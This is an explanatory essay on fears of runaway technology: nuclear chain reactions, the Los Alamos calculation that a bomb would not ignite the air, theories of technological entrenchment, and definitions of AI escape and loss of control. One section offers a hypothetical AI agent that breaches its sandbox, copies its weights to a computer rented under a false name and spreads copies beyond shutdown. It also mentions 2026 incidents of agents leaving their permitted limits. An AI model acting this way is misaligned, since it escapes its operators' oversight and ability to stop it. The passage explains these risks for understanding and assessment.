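# Fears of Runaway Technology, from the Ignition of the Atmosphere to AI Escape

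## What it means for a technology to run away

A runaway process sustains or accelerates itself once started, so removing the original cause no longer stops it. In a forest fire, for example, each burning tree heats the next long after the match is gone. Since the 1940s, people have feared that several new technologies could start such a process. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set the air on fire. Biologists in the 1970s asked whether a microbe with spliced genes might spread from the laboratory to the population outside. The worry about thinking machines is about as old as the one about the bomb. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped prepare, traces it to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

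In ordinary talk, "running away" covers at least four different things. A process can grow in a way that causes further growth. A substance, an organism or a program can escape the place where its operators meant to keep it. A machine can work against the people who run it. And a society can come to depend on a technology so heavily that it cannot give it up, even though every machine does exactly what its owner wants. Any of these can happen without the others. Chlorine that leaks from a tank has escaped, but it does not make more chlorine. Yeast multiplies in a brewer's vat but stays there. Cars do not resist their drivers, but a suburb laid out for driving cannot do without them. Evidence about one of the four may have no bearing on the others, so it helps to know which one a given fear is about.

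### Growth and the multiplication factor

Whether a process feeds itself depends on its multiplication factor, written k: the average number of new events that each event produces in the next generation. In a nuclear chain reaction the event is a fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. In an epidemic it is an infection. If a process starts with N₀ events and k stays constant, the number of events in generation n is

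N = N₀ · kⁿ

If a process starts with 1,000 events and k is 1.1, the hundredth generation contains about 14 million events. If k is 0.9, the hundredth generation contains 0.03 events on average, so the process has almost certainly died out. A dying process can still do damage, but the damage stays in proportion to the number of starting events. At k = 0.9, each starting event leads to an average of ten events in all, counting itself (the sum is 1/(1 − k)).

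Uranium-235, the isotope that fuelled one of the first bombs, shows how fast growth can be when k is above 1. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber briefed the scientists gathering at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the weapon. The notes of his lectures became the *Los Alamos Primer*, which Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer* calls mandatory reading on the origins of nuclear weapons. Nobody at the time knew exactly how many neutrons a fission releases on average, as Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* notes. Serber supposed that two neutrons from each fission would go on to split another nucleus, so k = 2, and estimated that about 80 generations would split a whole kilogram. His count of the nuclei was some twenty times too high. Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017) gives the correct count as 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei in a kilogram, which takes roughly 81 doublings,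 since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Serber's error barely affects the number of generations, because splitting twenty times as much uranium takes only four or five more doublings.

A generation lasts about ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so all 81 take about 0.8 microseconds. Half of the fissions happen in the last generation and 99.9 per cent in the last ten, so for most of that time almost nothing seems to be happening.

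The explosion also ends itself. Serber explained that the heat drives the uranium apart during the reaction, and as the material spreads, more neutrons escape through the surface without hitting anything, until k drops below 1. Other runaway processes slow down in similar ways, such as when a fire reaches a river or an infection runs short of people to infect. The growth rule with a fixed k therefore describes how a runaway process begins, but how far it gets depends on what lowers k and when.

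### Why the first reactor did not run away

A process with k above 1 can still be controlled. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite bricks and natural uranium with no cooling system. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, held k below 1. When the physicist George Weil drew out the last rod, k rose just above 1 and the number of neutrons began to climb. Fermi ended the run by ordering the rods back in.

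The team had time to do this because a few neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge at the instant of fission. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from the radioactive fragments of the split nucleus, which emit them after a delay of anywhere from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. The average delay is about 13 seconds.

The growth rule shows how much difference this small share makes. If k is 1.0006, the power takes about 1,155 generations to double. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, so if every neutron were prompt, the power would double about every 1.2 seconds. Including the late neutrons raises the average generation time to nearly a tenth of a second and the doubling time to more than a minute and a half, which is long enough for a person to push in a rod.

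Delayed neutrons provide this protection only while the chain reaction needs them to keep going. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth on their own, a state engineers call prompt criticality, and the doubling time falls to a small fraction of a second. Bomb designers aim far beyond that point. Reactor operators try to stay below it, but at Chernobyl in 1986 they failed. Physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi's team could count on them in advance. Two useful questions about any growing process are therefore how its doubling time compares with the time people need to notice and act, and whether they have some equivalent of a control rod.

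### Technologies that a society cannot give up

A different complaint is that technology as a whole has escaped human control. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) studied the belief that technology follows its own course, whatever people want. He called the notion "patently bizarre" on its surface, and wanted to know why so many level-headed people held it. One of them was the quantum physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote that technical civilisation had gone "far beyond any control through human forces".

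Winner found that writers used the phrase for several different complaints. Some meant that an expanding scientific technology was gradually absorbing and remaking the human world. Others meant that large technical systems seem to grow by themselves, or that individuals are dwarfed by an apparatus they must use to survive. None of these complaints requires a machine to have a will. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* (2018) reproduces a passage in which Winner proposed replacing the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?", to ask whether certain requirements steer an advanced society regardless of who holds office. In a part of the book excerpted by Mars Hill Audio, he described one mechanism, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A school that comes to teach whatever its tests can measure would be an example.

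Winner also reported the views of the idea's critics. George Kateb, a defender of utopian thought, scoffed at the idea of machines that develop a will of their own and enslave their makers, and attributed such visions to fear and hatred of the machine. Seymour Melman, who wrote on the American arms economy, objected that a theory of runaway weapons draws attention away from the officials who decide to build them. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. Winner granted that such criticisms made a great deal of sense. He also gave an example that strongly supports Melman's point. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime.

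Melman's objection applies to many later claims that nobody can stop a technology, because often somebody could stop it but would prefer not to. But the objection does not settle Winner's question. A government has the legal power to switch off its electricity grid, but it cannot do so without causing enormous harm.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) how societies get into this position. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people know too little at first because an early technology is still changing shape, and its effects show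 only after people have built it into products and used those products on a large scale.

Changing a technology late is costly because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. He measured it by "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. In cases including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, he found long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. Entrenchment can also reinforce itself. In what he called the hedging circle, planners forecast generous growth in energy demand and build plants to meet it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Every step of this loop depends on human decisions, and people can in principle decide otherwise.

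To cope with the dilemma, Collingridge advised societies to keep several options open and to prefer choices whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to correct. Critics replied that he separated technology too neatly from society, and Genus and Stirling add that he never said who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could have real influence over it. The dilemma is also a pattern he drew from past cases, and it may not fit new ones. It did not fit the Chicago pile very well, because Fermi's group measured how the neutrons multiplied as the pile grew and knew a good deal about the danger before the pile was large enough to be dangerous.

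### Breach, escape and loss of control

All four meanings of "running away" apply to AI at once, and the terms for them need some care. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little or no human supervision. Its operators often put it in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach, for instance by cutting off the internet. A sandbox is a form of containment, a set of limits meant to keep a hazardous thing where its operators put it. Other forms include the steel vessel around a reactor and the sealed cabinet in a microbiology laboratory.

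A containment breach occurs when something acts or spreads beyond the limits set for it, whether or not anyone can still stop it. AI escape is narrower: an AI system continues to run or act outside its operators' limits when they cannot promptly stop it. Loss of control is narrower still. Under the usual definition, from Bengio and colleagues, it means that nobody any longer controls one or more AI systems and that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

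Suppose a company runs an agent in a sandbox, and the agent commits a breach by finding a badly configured connection and sending a message to an outside server. If an engineer sees this and ends the program a minute later, nothing has escaped. Now suppose the agent first copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a computer rented under a false name. This is an escape, because the company cannot switch off that copy, but it is not yet a loss of control, because the owner of the rented computer still can. It would become a loss of control if copies went on running and neither the company nor the hosts nor any government could shut them down without intolerable harm or expense. The growth rule applies to the copies as it does to neutrons. If each copy sets up, on average, more than one new copy before somebody deletes it, k is above 1 and the number of copies grows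 despite the deletions.

The agent in this story need not be hostile, since it may have crossed the limit by accident or because someone told it to. People could also lose control without any growth, if a single system ran something vital and nobody dared or managed to turn it off.

Bengio and colleagues use a second wording in their glossary, where there is "no clear path to regaining control". A case can meet one wording and not the other, since shutting down a large share of the world's data centres would be a clear path but an extremely costly one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on whether regaining control is costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so widely that their own control weakens. Winner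 and Collingridge were concerned with the passive kind too.

Other definitions of loss of control are much looser. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An AI that is merely unpredictable would therefore qualify, although the paper leaves such cases out of its assessment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and accepts that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a case. Some schemes try to place small and large failures on one scale. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, distinguishes mere deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has warning levels up to 5, at which corrective measures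 no longer work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

The strict sense of "runaway" is better for judging whether a fear is justified. Under the loose sense, every malfunction counts as a runaway, and people can mistake proof that small failures happen for proof that the large one is near. The loose sense is useful for early warning. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their permitted limits were containment breaches, and determining how much further any of them went requires the facts of each case.

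### Kinds of evidence

People have judged fears of runaway technology by very different kinds of evidence. Before the first atomic test, physicists had to rely on calculation to rule out atmospheric ignition, a self-sustaining fusion reaction that would spread through the air, and much of what outsiders know about their confidence comes from testimony. Defenders of particle colliders could point out that cosmic rays have long produced similar collisions in nature. Biologists could run experiments on the microbes they were worried about. Accidents such as Chernobyl, or computer worms that spread further than their authors intended, show what a real failure looks like, but only after it has happened. People can also consult the track record of earlier alarms and expert forecasts. A calculation can settle whether k exceeds 1 if someone can measure the quantities that go into it, as Fermi's group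 could. Nobody can calculate in this way whether an AI agent will work against its operators, so that judgment has to rest on experiments, incidents and theoretical argument. The record of earlier technologies is nearly the only evidence on whether a society will be able to give one up.

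## The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the air

Scientists joked about setting the world alight decades before anyone could have tried it. In 1903 the physicist William Dampier Whetham reported a "playful suggestion" by Ernest Rutherford, who was then working out how radioactive elements decay. Rutherford had said that, with the right detonator, a wave of atomic disintegration might pass through matter and make the world vanish in smoke. In another version of the joke, some fool in a laboratory accidentally blows up the universe.

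Francis Aston raised the same possibility more seriously in his Nobel lecture of 1922. He had weighed atoms precisely enough to see that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than the one helium atom they could form, so turning hydrogen into helium would release the difference as energy. He warned of a remote chance that this energy would detonate everything nearby. All the hydrogen on Earth might then transform at once, and the planet would look from afar like a new star. In his Nobel lecture of 1935, Frédéric Joliot imagined explosive transmutations spreading through all the elements of the planet, and wondered whether the same process made some stars suddenly flare up.

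None of them could say how likely this was. Aston knew roughly how much energy hydrogen contained, but he could not calculate how fast a given reaction would release it or how fast the surroundings would carry it away. In 1938 George Gamow and Edward Teller published a method for calculating how fast nuclei fuse in a hot gas, which they had developed to explain why stars shine.

Teller applied the idea to bombs. Enrico Fermi had suggested to him in 1941 that the heat of a fission bomb might start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Teller spent the next decade trying to build such a weapon. In July 1942 he discussed it with a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. A bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the air. The nuclear astrophysicists Wiescher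 and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, credit Teller with raising this fear at the meeting. Bethe estimated that the bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure needed, but he could not prove it because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project who was later associated with a figure of three chances in a million.

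The fullest surviving calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They finished it in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, and it stayed secret until 1979. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but historians know it only from references to it. LA-602 therefore probably shows the kind of reasoning physicists relied on before the test, but it does not show how much of that reasoning they had completed by then.

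### Why they worried about nitrogen

Fusion joins two light nuclei, and it releases energy when the particles end up more tightly bound than they were before. All nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they must collide very fast to overcome this repulsion, called the Coulomb barrier, and get close enough to fuse. Physicists measure these energies in millions of electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. Burning a molecule of fuel releases a few electronvolts, while fusing two nuclei can release millions. Physicists can also express temperature in these units, because it is a measure of the average energy of particles. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees.

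Nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the air, and its nucleus holds together less tightly than those of oxygen or carbon, so rearranging it yields more energy. Two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the common form, can combine in several ways. Modern atomic masses give these energies:

| Products | Energy released |
|---|---|
| Silicon-28 and a gamma ray | 27.2 MeV |
| Magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) | 17.2 MeV |
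| Aluminium-27 and a proton | 15.6 MeV |
| Oxygen-16 and carbon-12 | 10.5 MeV |

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set the silicon reaction aside because it is rare and the gamma ray would carry much of the reaction's energy out of the hot region. They assumed that every fusion produced magnesium, and used a slightly higher figure of 17.7 MeV for the energy released.

They also considered hydrogen, since a large explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam. A proton striking ordinary nitrogen releases too little energy to ignite the air. A proton striking nitrogen-15 releases more, but less than half a per cent of nitrogen is nitrogen-15. Two ordinary hydrogen nuclei react extremely slowly, because one of the protons has to turn into a neutron as they meet. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees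 this reaction would take billions of years to use up a star's hydrogen. The reaction is too slow to explode by a factor of at least 10¹⁷.

### How much energy fusion could supply

To find out whether the fire would spread, the three men compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose heat. The heating rate, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

heating = ½ · n · σ · v · Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), v is the average speed at which they approach each other, and Q is the energy from each fusion, 17.7 MeV. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. The cross-section, σ, expresses the chance of a reaction as the size of a target, so a larger cross-section means a reaction is more likely.

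Nobody had measured σ for two nitrogen nuclei, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that the nuclei fuse every time they touch. This makes σ equal to the target's cross-sectional area, which they put at 2 barns (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In effect, they counted a fusion whenever the centres of two nuclei came within about 8 femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre) of each other.

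At a temperature of 10 MeV, nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres per second, some 6 per cent of the speed of light. Multiplying the density of nuclei (n), the reaction cross-section (σ) and this speed (v) gives a rate of about 150,000 fusions per second for each nucleus, so a nucleus would last about seven microseconds on average before fusing. The heating rate would be roughly 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

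At lower temperatures most nuclei cannot get over the Coulomb barrier, which is about 9 MeV high for two nitrogen nuclei. They can sometimes pass through it by quantum tunnelling, but the odds fall steeply as their energy drops. The report gives one curve that accounts for this and another that ignores it by keeping the cross-section constant at 2 barns. The second curve greatly exaggerates the heating of cooler air, but the two agree at very high temperatures.

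### How fast hot air loses energy

At these temperatures atoms break up into bare nuclei and loose electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray, a process called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Most of the X-rays escape the hot region, because air is nearly transparent to them over the distances involved at first, and the energy they carry away no longer helps nuclei to fuse.

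The report takes only a few lines to dismiss the possibility that a big enough fireball would trap its own X-rays and stay hot. A short calculation shows why. The energy needed to fill a space with radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature. At 10 MeV, filling a cubic centimetre of air with radiation would take about 10¹⁵ times as much energy as fusing all its nitrogen could provide. Even if the air trapped every X-ray and all the nitrogen burned, the temperature would reach only about 16 million degrees, at which nitrogen hardly fuses.

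The energy lost through X-rays depends on how hot the electrons are, and they can be cooler than the nuclei. Fusion gives its energy to nuclei, which share it quickly with other nuclei because they have similar masses. They pass it to the much lighter electrons far more slowly, just as a bowling ball loses little speed when it hits a ping-pong ball. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the electrons' temperature by finding the point at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are at only about half an MeV.

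Cooler electrons radiate less, so allowing for two temperatures lowers the calculated loss and narrows the margin of safety. Assuming a single temperature would have greatly overstated that margin.

### The safety factor

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" defines the "safety factor" as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of heating. If it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out. A safety factor above 1 therefore has the same role as a multiplication factor k below 1 in a chain reaction, although the two numbers measure different things.

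The safety factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, where nuclei rarely get through the barrier. It falls rapidly as the air gets hotter, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, where fusion would replace about 62 per cent of the energy the air was losing. The report's abstract calls this fall the only disquieting feature of the result.

A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if the cross-section were a best guess. The true cross-section would have to be 3.2 barns instead of 2 to bring the factor down to 1. Some reactions have cross-sections far above the geometric size of the nucleus, because in quantum mechanics a slow, light particle has no sharp position and can in effect touch a nucleus from a distance. A slow neutron can react with certain nuclei as if they were thousands of times larger than they are. But a nitrogen nucleus at 10 MeV is heavy and fast, so the blur in its position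 is only about half a femtometre. Adding that to the 8 femtometres already assumed gives about 2.3 barns, well short of 3.2.

The air would also lose energy through inverse Compton scattering, in which an X-ray that meets a hot electron usually comes away with more energy than it had. This does not matter in a small fireball, because the X-rays escape before they meet an electron. At ordinary air density, an X-ray travels roughly 50 metres on average before it meets one, and a fireball would have to be at least that large to spread. The extra loss would therefore begin at about the size at which the fireball could otherwise start to spread. According to the abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this loss would make a chain reaction in air "impossible" even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

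### Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius

All of this assumes that something has already heated the air to 10 MeV, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also asked whether a bomb could do that. Heating a small pocket would not be enough, because the alpha particles from fusion would escape with their energy. In ordinary air, an alpha particle of this energy stops within about 20 centimetres because electrons slow it down. In air at billions of degrees, the electrons are already moving so fast that they hardly slow it. The three physicists took 57 metres as the distance it would travel, and therefore as the smallest radius of a ball of air that could keep enough of its energy to go on burning.

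The energy needed to heat this ball can be worked out as follows.

1. A ball 57 metres in radius has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and contains about 3.1 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. Each nucleus has seven electrons, which makes about 2.2 × 10³² electrons.
2. At a temperature of 10 MeV a nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, one and a half times the temperature. The nuclei together need about 4.7 × 10³² MeV.
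3. The electrons, at about half an MeV, have an average energy of some 1.2 MeV each and need a further 2.6 × 10³² MeV.
4. The total is about 7.3 × 10³² MeV. This equals some 28,000 megatons of TNT, or 1.4 million Trinity explosions.

A kilogram of uranium-235 or plutonium, roughly the amount that split in the Trinity bomb, releases about 4.6 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus splits, so a bomb would have to split roughly 1,600 tonnes to ignite the air. This figure assumes that all the energy heats the air. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available, because the rest leaves as radiation. That raises the requirement to about 160,000 tonnes, which as solid uranium would fill a cube 20 metres on a side.

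"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" noted that a hydrogen bomb could be more dangerous than this suggests. Deuterium nuclei have so little charge that electrons passing them radiate weakly, so less of the energy turns into X-rays inside the bomb. The air might also ignite more easily if fusing nitrogen produced carbon and oxygen nuclei instead of alpha particles. The carbon and oxygen nuclei would stop sooner because of their greater charge, so a ball of heated air only about 7 metres in radius might be enough. Heating it would take about 540 times less energy, or some 50 megatons, which is about the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

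That figure is less worrying than it looks. The carbon-oxygen reaction releases 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. All 50 megatons would also have to go into less than two tonnes of air, but the bomb weighed about 27 tonnes and heated its own debris first. Still, the figure does mean that the amount of energy required was only part of the argument. The safety factor is the stronger part because it holds for a bomb of any size.

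### Why they exaggerated the danger

Since so much was unknown, the authors adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch and that every fusion releases as much energy as the most productive likely reaction. They left out several effects that would have reduced the energy available, because they could not say how large those effects were.

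This policy makes the conclusion stronger than a best estimate would have. If a safety factor of 1.6 had been a best estimate, a modest error could have meant that the true factor was below 1. But the paper used values chosen so that nearly every correction would raise the factor. The conclusion did not require knowing the real cross-section, only that it was no larger than the one used. The exaggeration also applied to the less certain side of the calculation. Heating depended on nuclear reactions that nobody had measured, whereas energy loss depended mostly on the behaviour of electric charges, which physicists understood well.

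The method's weakness is that it covers only what its users have thought of. They can deliberately overestimate a quantity in the calculation, but a reaction they leave out counts as zero. Physicists missed a reaction before the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which turned out far more powerful than planned. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 also omits a reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. This reaction could not have ignited anything, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

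People who assess AI systems can copy part of this approach. They can assume that a model will try to get past its restrictions at every opportunity, much as the physicists assumed that every collision leads to fusion, and then check whether the restrictions hold. It is harder to make a worst-case assumption about what the model can do. The size of a nucleus limited how large the cross-section could be, but nobody knows of a similar limit on the ways an AI agent might use an internet connection.

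### What the authors were still unsure about

LA-602 makes a weaker claim in its conclusion than in its abstract. The abstract calls a chain reaction in air impossible, at least when Compton scattering is included, but the conclusion is only that it is "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread is even less likely.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave two reasons for caution. Their calculation of how the reaction would die out treated it as a simple flat wave moving through the air, and they admitted a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". They also thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. More cross-section measurements could improve that basis, but they could not show that the three had considered every way air might burn.

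They added that even if the reaction stopped by itself after a few hundred metres, the shock through the ground and the radioactive contamination could be catastrophic worldwide. The energy involved supports their warning, since fusing all the nitrogen in a ball of air 300 metres in radius would release about 1.5 million megatons.

### Later checks

The fear outlasted the Trinity test because bombs kept getting bigger. Hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy as the first fission bombs. Underwater tests raised the same question about water, which is denser than air and contains far more hydrogen. Some scientists wondered whether the oxygen in seawater might fuse.

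In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross-sections. Physicists there fired nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen and oxygen at oxygen, and counted how often they fused. One of them, Alexander Zucker, later recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the numbers mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measurements showed nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Later work suggests that the cross-section probably never exceeds about 1 barn. If so, the lowest safety factor is about 3.2, twice the figure in LA-602.

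The measurements also confirmed that real explosions are far from the dangerous range. A bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million degrees, and the nuclei most likely to fuse at that temperature have energies of a few hundred thousand electronvolts, far below the 9 MeV barrier. The safety factor comes closest to 1 at a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees.

The difficulty of getting deuterium to burn in a weapon is some evidence that a bomb would not ignite the air. It took designers years of work and a special design, in which a fission bomb first compresses and heats the fuel. Nitrogen is harder to fuse because its nuclei carry seven units of charge each, compared with one for deuterium, so they repel each other 49 times as strongly at the same distance. If deuterium needs such careful arrangement, nitrogen is very unlikely to start burning by accident in a gas as thin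 as air.

In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The air did not ignite. This was a direct test of the conclusion, but it could only show that one explosion was safe, not how large the margin of safety was. "The limits were luckily never tested," Wiescher told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024). He thought the air was too thin to burn, and added that people in the early years of testing did not know how reliable their models were, though the models turned out to be pretty good.

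In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory worked out what an atmosphere or ocean would have to be like for a nuclear detonation to travel through it indefinitely. They treated separately the case in which matter is much hotter than the radiation around it, as in LA-602, and the case in which the two have similar temperatures. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances.

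In seawater, about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. Weaver and Wood found that an ocean could burn if the proportion were twenty times higher, one in 300, and if something set it off with 20 million megatons of energy, 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 bomb.

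## What the bomb's makers said about the risk

The calculations show why the air did not burn, but not how sure the physicists were in July 1945 or how they decided to go ahead with the test. For that, historians depend on what people said, mostly long afterwards.

| Witness | Date | Time since the event | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Teller, in a letter to Enrico Fermi | October 1945 | 3 months after Trinity | A hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air, but the risk had been greater at Trinity |
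| David Hawkins, the project's official historian | 1947 | 2 years after Trinity | Ignition was impossible |
| Arthur Compton, in his memoir *Atomic Quest* | 1956 | 14 years after Oppenheimer's visit | The two men had discussed a possible catastrophe |
| Compton, as the novelist Pearl Buck reported him | 1959 | 17 years after the visit | He would have stopped the project if the chance exceeded three in a million |
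| Albert Speer, in his memoirs | 1970 | 28 years after his talk with Heisenberg | Heisenberg would not promise that a chain reaction would stop |
| Hans Bethe, in print, in interviews and by email | 1976 to 2000 | 34 to 58 years after the Berkeley meeting | There was never any danger |

### Oppenheimer's visit to Compton

After Teller raised the possibility at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer went to see Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and was then his superior. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton met him at the station and drove him to a holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan. The science writer Philip Ball dated the trip to July 1943 in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, but Bethe also placed it in 1942.

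Summaries of Compton's memoir differ over what he and Oppenheimer decided. Wiescher and Langanke write that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Ball writes that the pair felt they had to continue, because German scientists might also be building a bomb, and that they would meanwhile try to work out how large the danger was. Both summaries could be right, since nobody had a bomb to test in 1942 and the two men could continue the project while leaving the question open.

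Compton's memory of the conversation was inexact. Ball points out that Compton seems to have thought the visit followed the discovery of fusion itself, when only the idea of starting fusion with a fission bomb was recent. Physicists had known about fusion for years. Arthur Eddington had proposed in the 1920s that it powers the stars, and Mark Oliphant had produced it in an accelerator in 1932.

Bethe remembered a much shorter scare. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, whose transcript appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe said that Teller's question caused "great excitement" among the eight or so physicists at Berkeley, and that Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility. Bethe then calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it incredibly unlikely. He thought this quickly convinced Teller, and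 Oppenheimer too once he was back from seeing Compton. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and would not have bothered to go to Michigan.

### The figure of three in a million

Buck's article appeared in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, under the title "The bomb – the end of the world?" In it, Compton said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, an Inside Science article, reproduces the passage that made Buck's article famous. Compton said he would not go on with the project if the chance of the explosion vaporising the Earth proved more than about three in a million. Buck continued: "Calculation proved the figures slightly less."

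The passage gives both a limit that Compton set and a calculated result just below it. Later writers often treated the two as one or miscopied the number. Horgan, for example, gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

No known calculation could have produced such a result. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no estimate of the risk in the 1946 report on igniting the air, nor anything from which he could derive one. The report's safety factor is a ratio of two rates, not a probability. Turning a factor of 1.6 into odds requires judging how likely it was that the cross-section was that much larger than assumed, or that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had overlooked a way for air to burn. They mentioned the second possibility but did not put a number on it.

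Bethe offered several explanations of where the figure came from. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Buck had no scientific training, and a misunderstanding would account for the missing calculation. Ball adds that many of the quotations in her article repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, which makes him wonder how much of the interview took place. But if she copied those passages, they are at least in Compton's own words.

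Kent doubted that the mistake was Buck's, because as far as he knew Compton never corrected her. The article made Compton look willing to risk everyone's life, and he could have corrected it with a short letter at any time before his death in 1962. Kent concluded that Compton probably did say what Buck reported. Compton's silence is fairly weak evidence, though. The article caused no controversy in 1959, as Kent also notes, so Compton may have seen no need to reply.

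In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure, and Bethe replied through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. This time Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said it was far, far too large. Invention would explain both the lack of a source and Compton's silence, but it does not fit easily with Bethe's earlier claim that the error was Buck's. Bethe was not present when Buck and Compton spoke, so both explanations were guesses.

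He had told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations and that the danger was still "spooking in his mind" years later. If Compton had not seen the results, he might well have kept talking about chances. But in Buck's article, Compton is satisfied that calculation had settled the matter. Compton was also well able to judge the physics. The scattering of X-rays by electrons, one of the ways hot air loses energy, is named after him.

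Compton might also have been describing only the level of risk he would accept, a limit anyone can choose without calculating anything. If he was told that the air would not ignite, he or Buck could have turned this into the statement that the figures came out "slightly less". Kent likewise takes three in a million to be roughly the point at which Compton thought the risk became unacceptable. This explanation fits the evidence best, although it leaves the choice of three unexplained.

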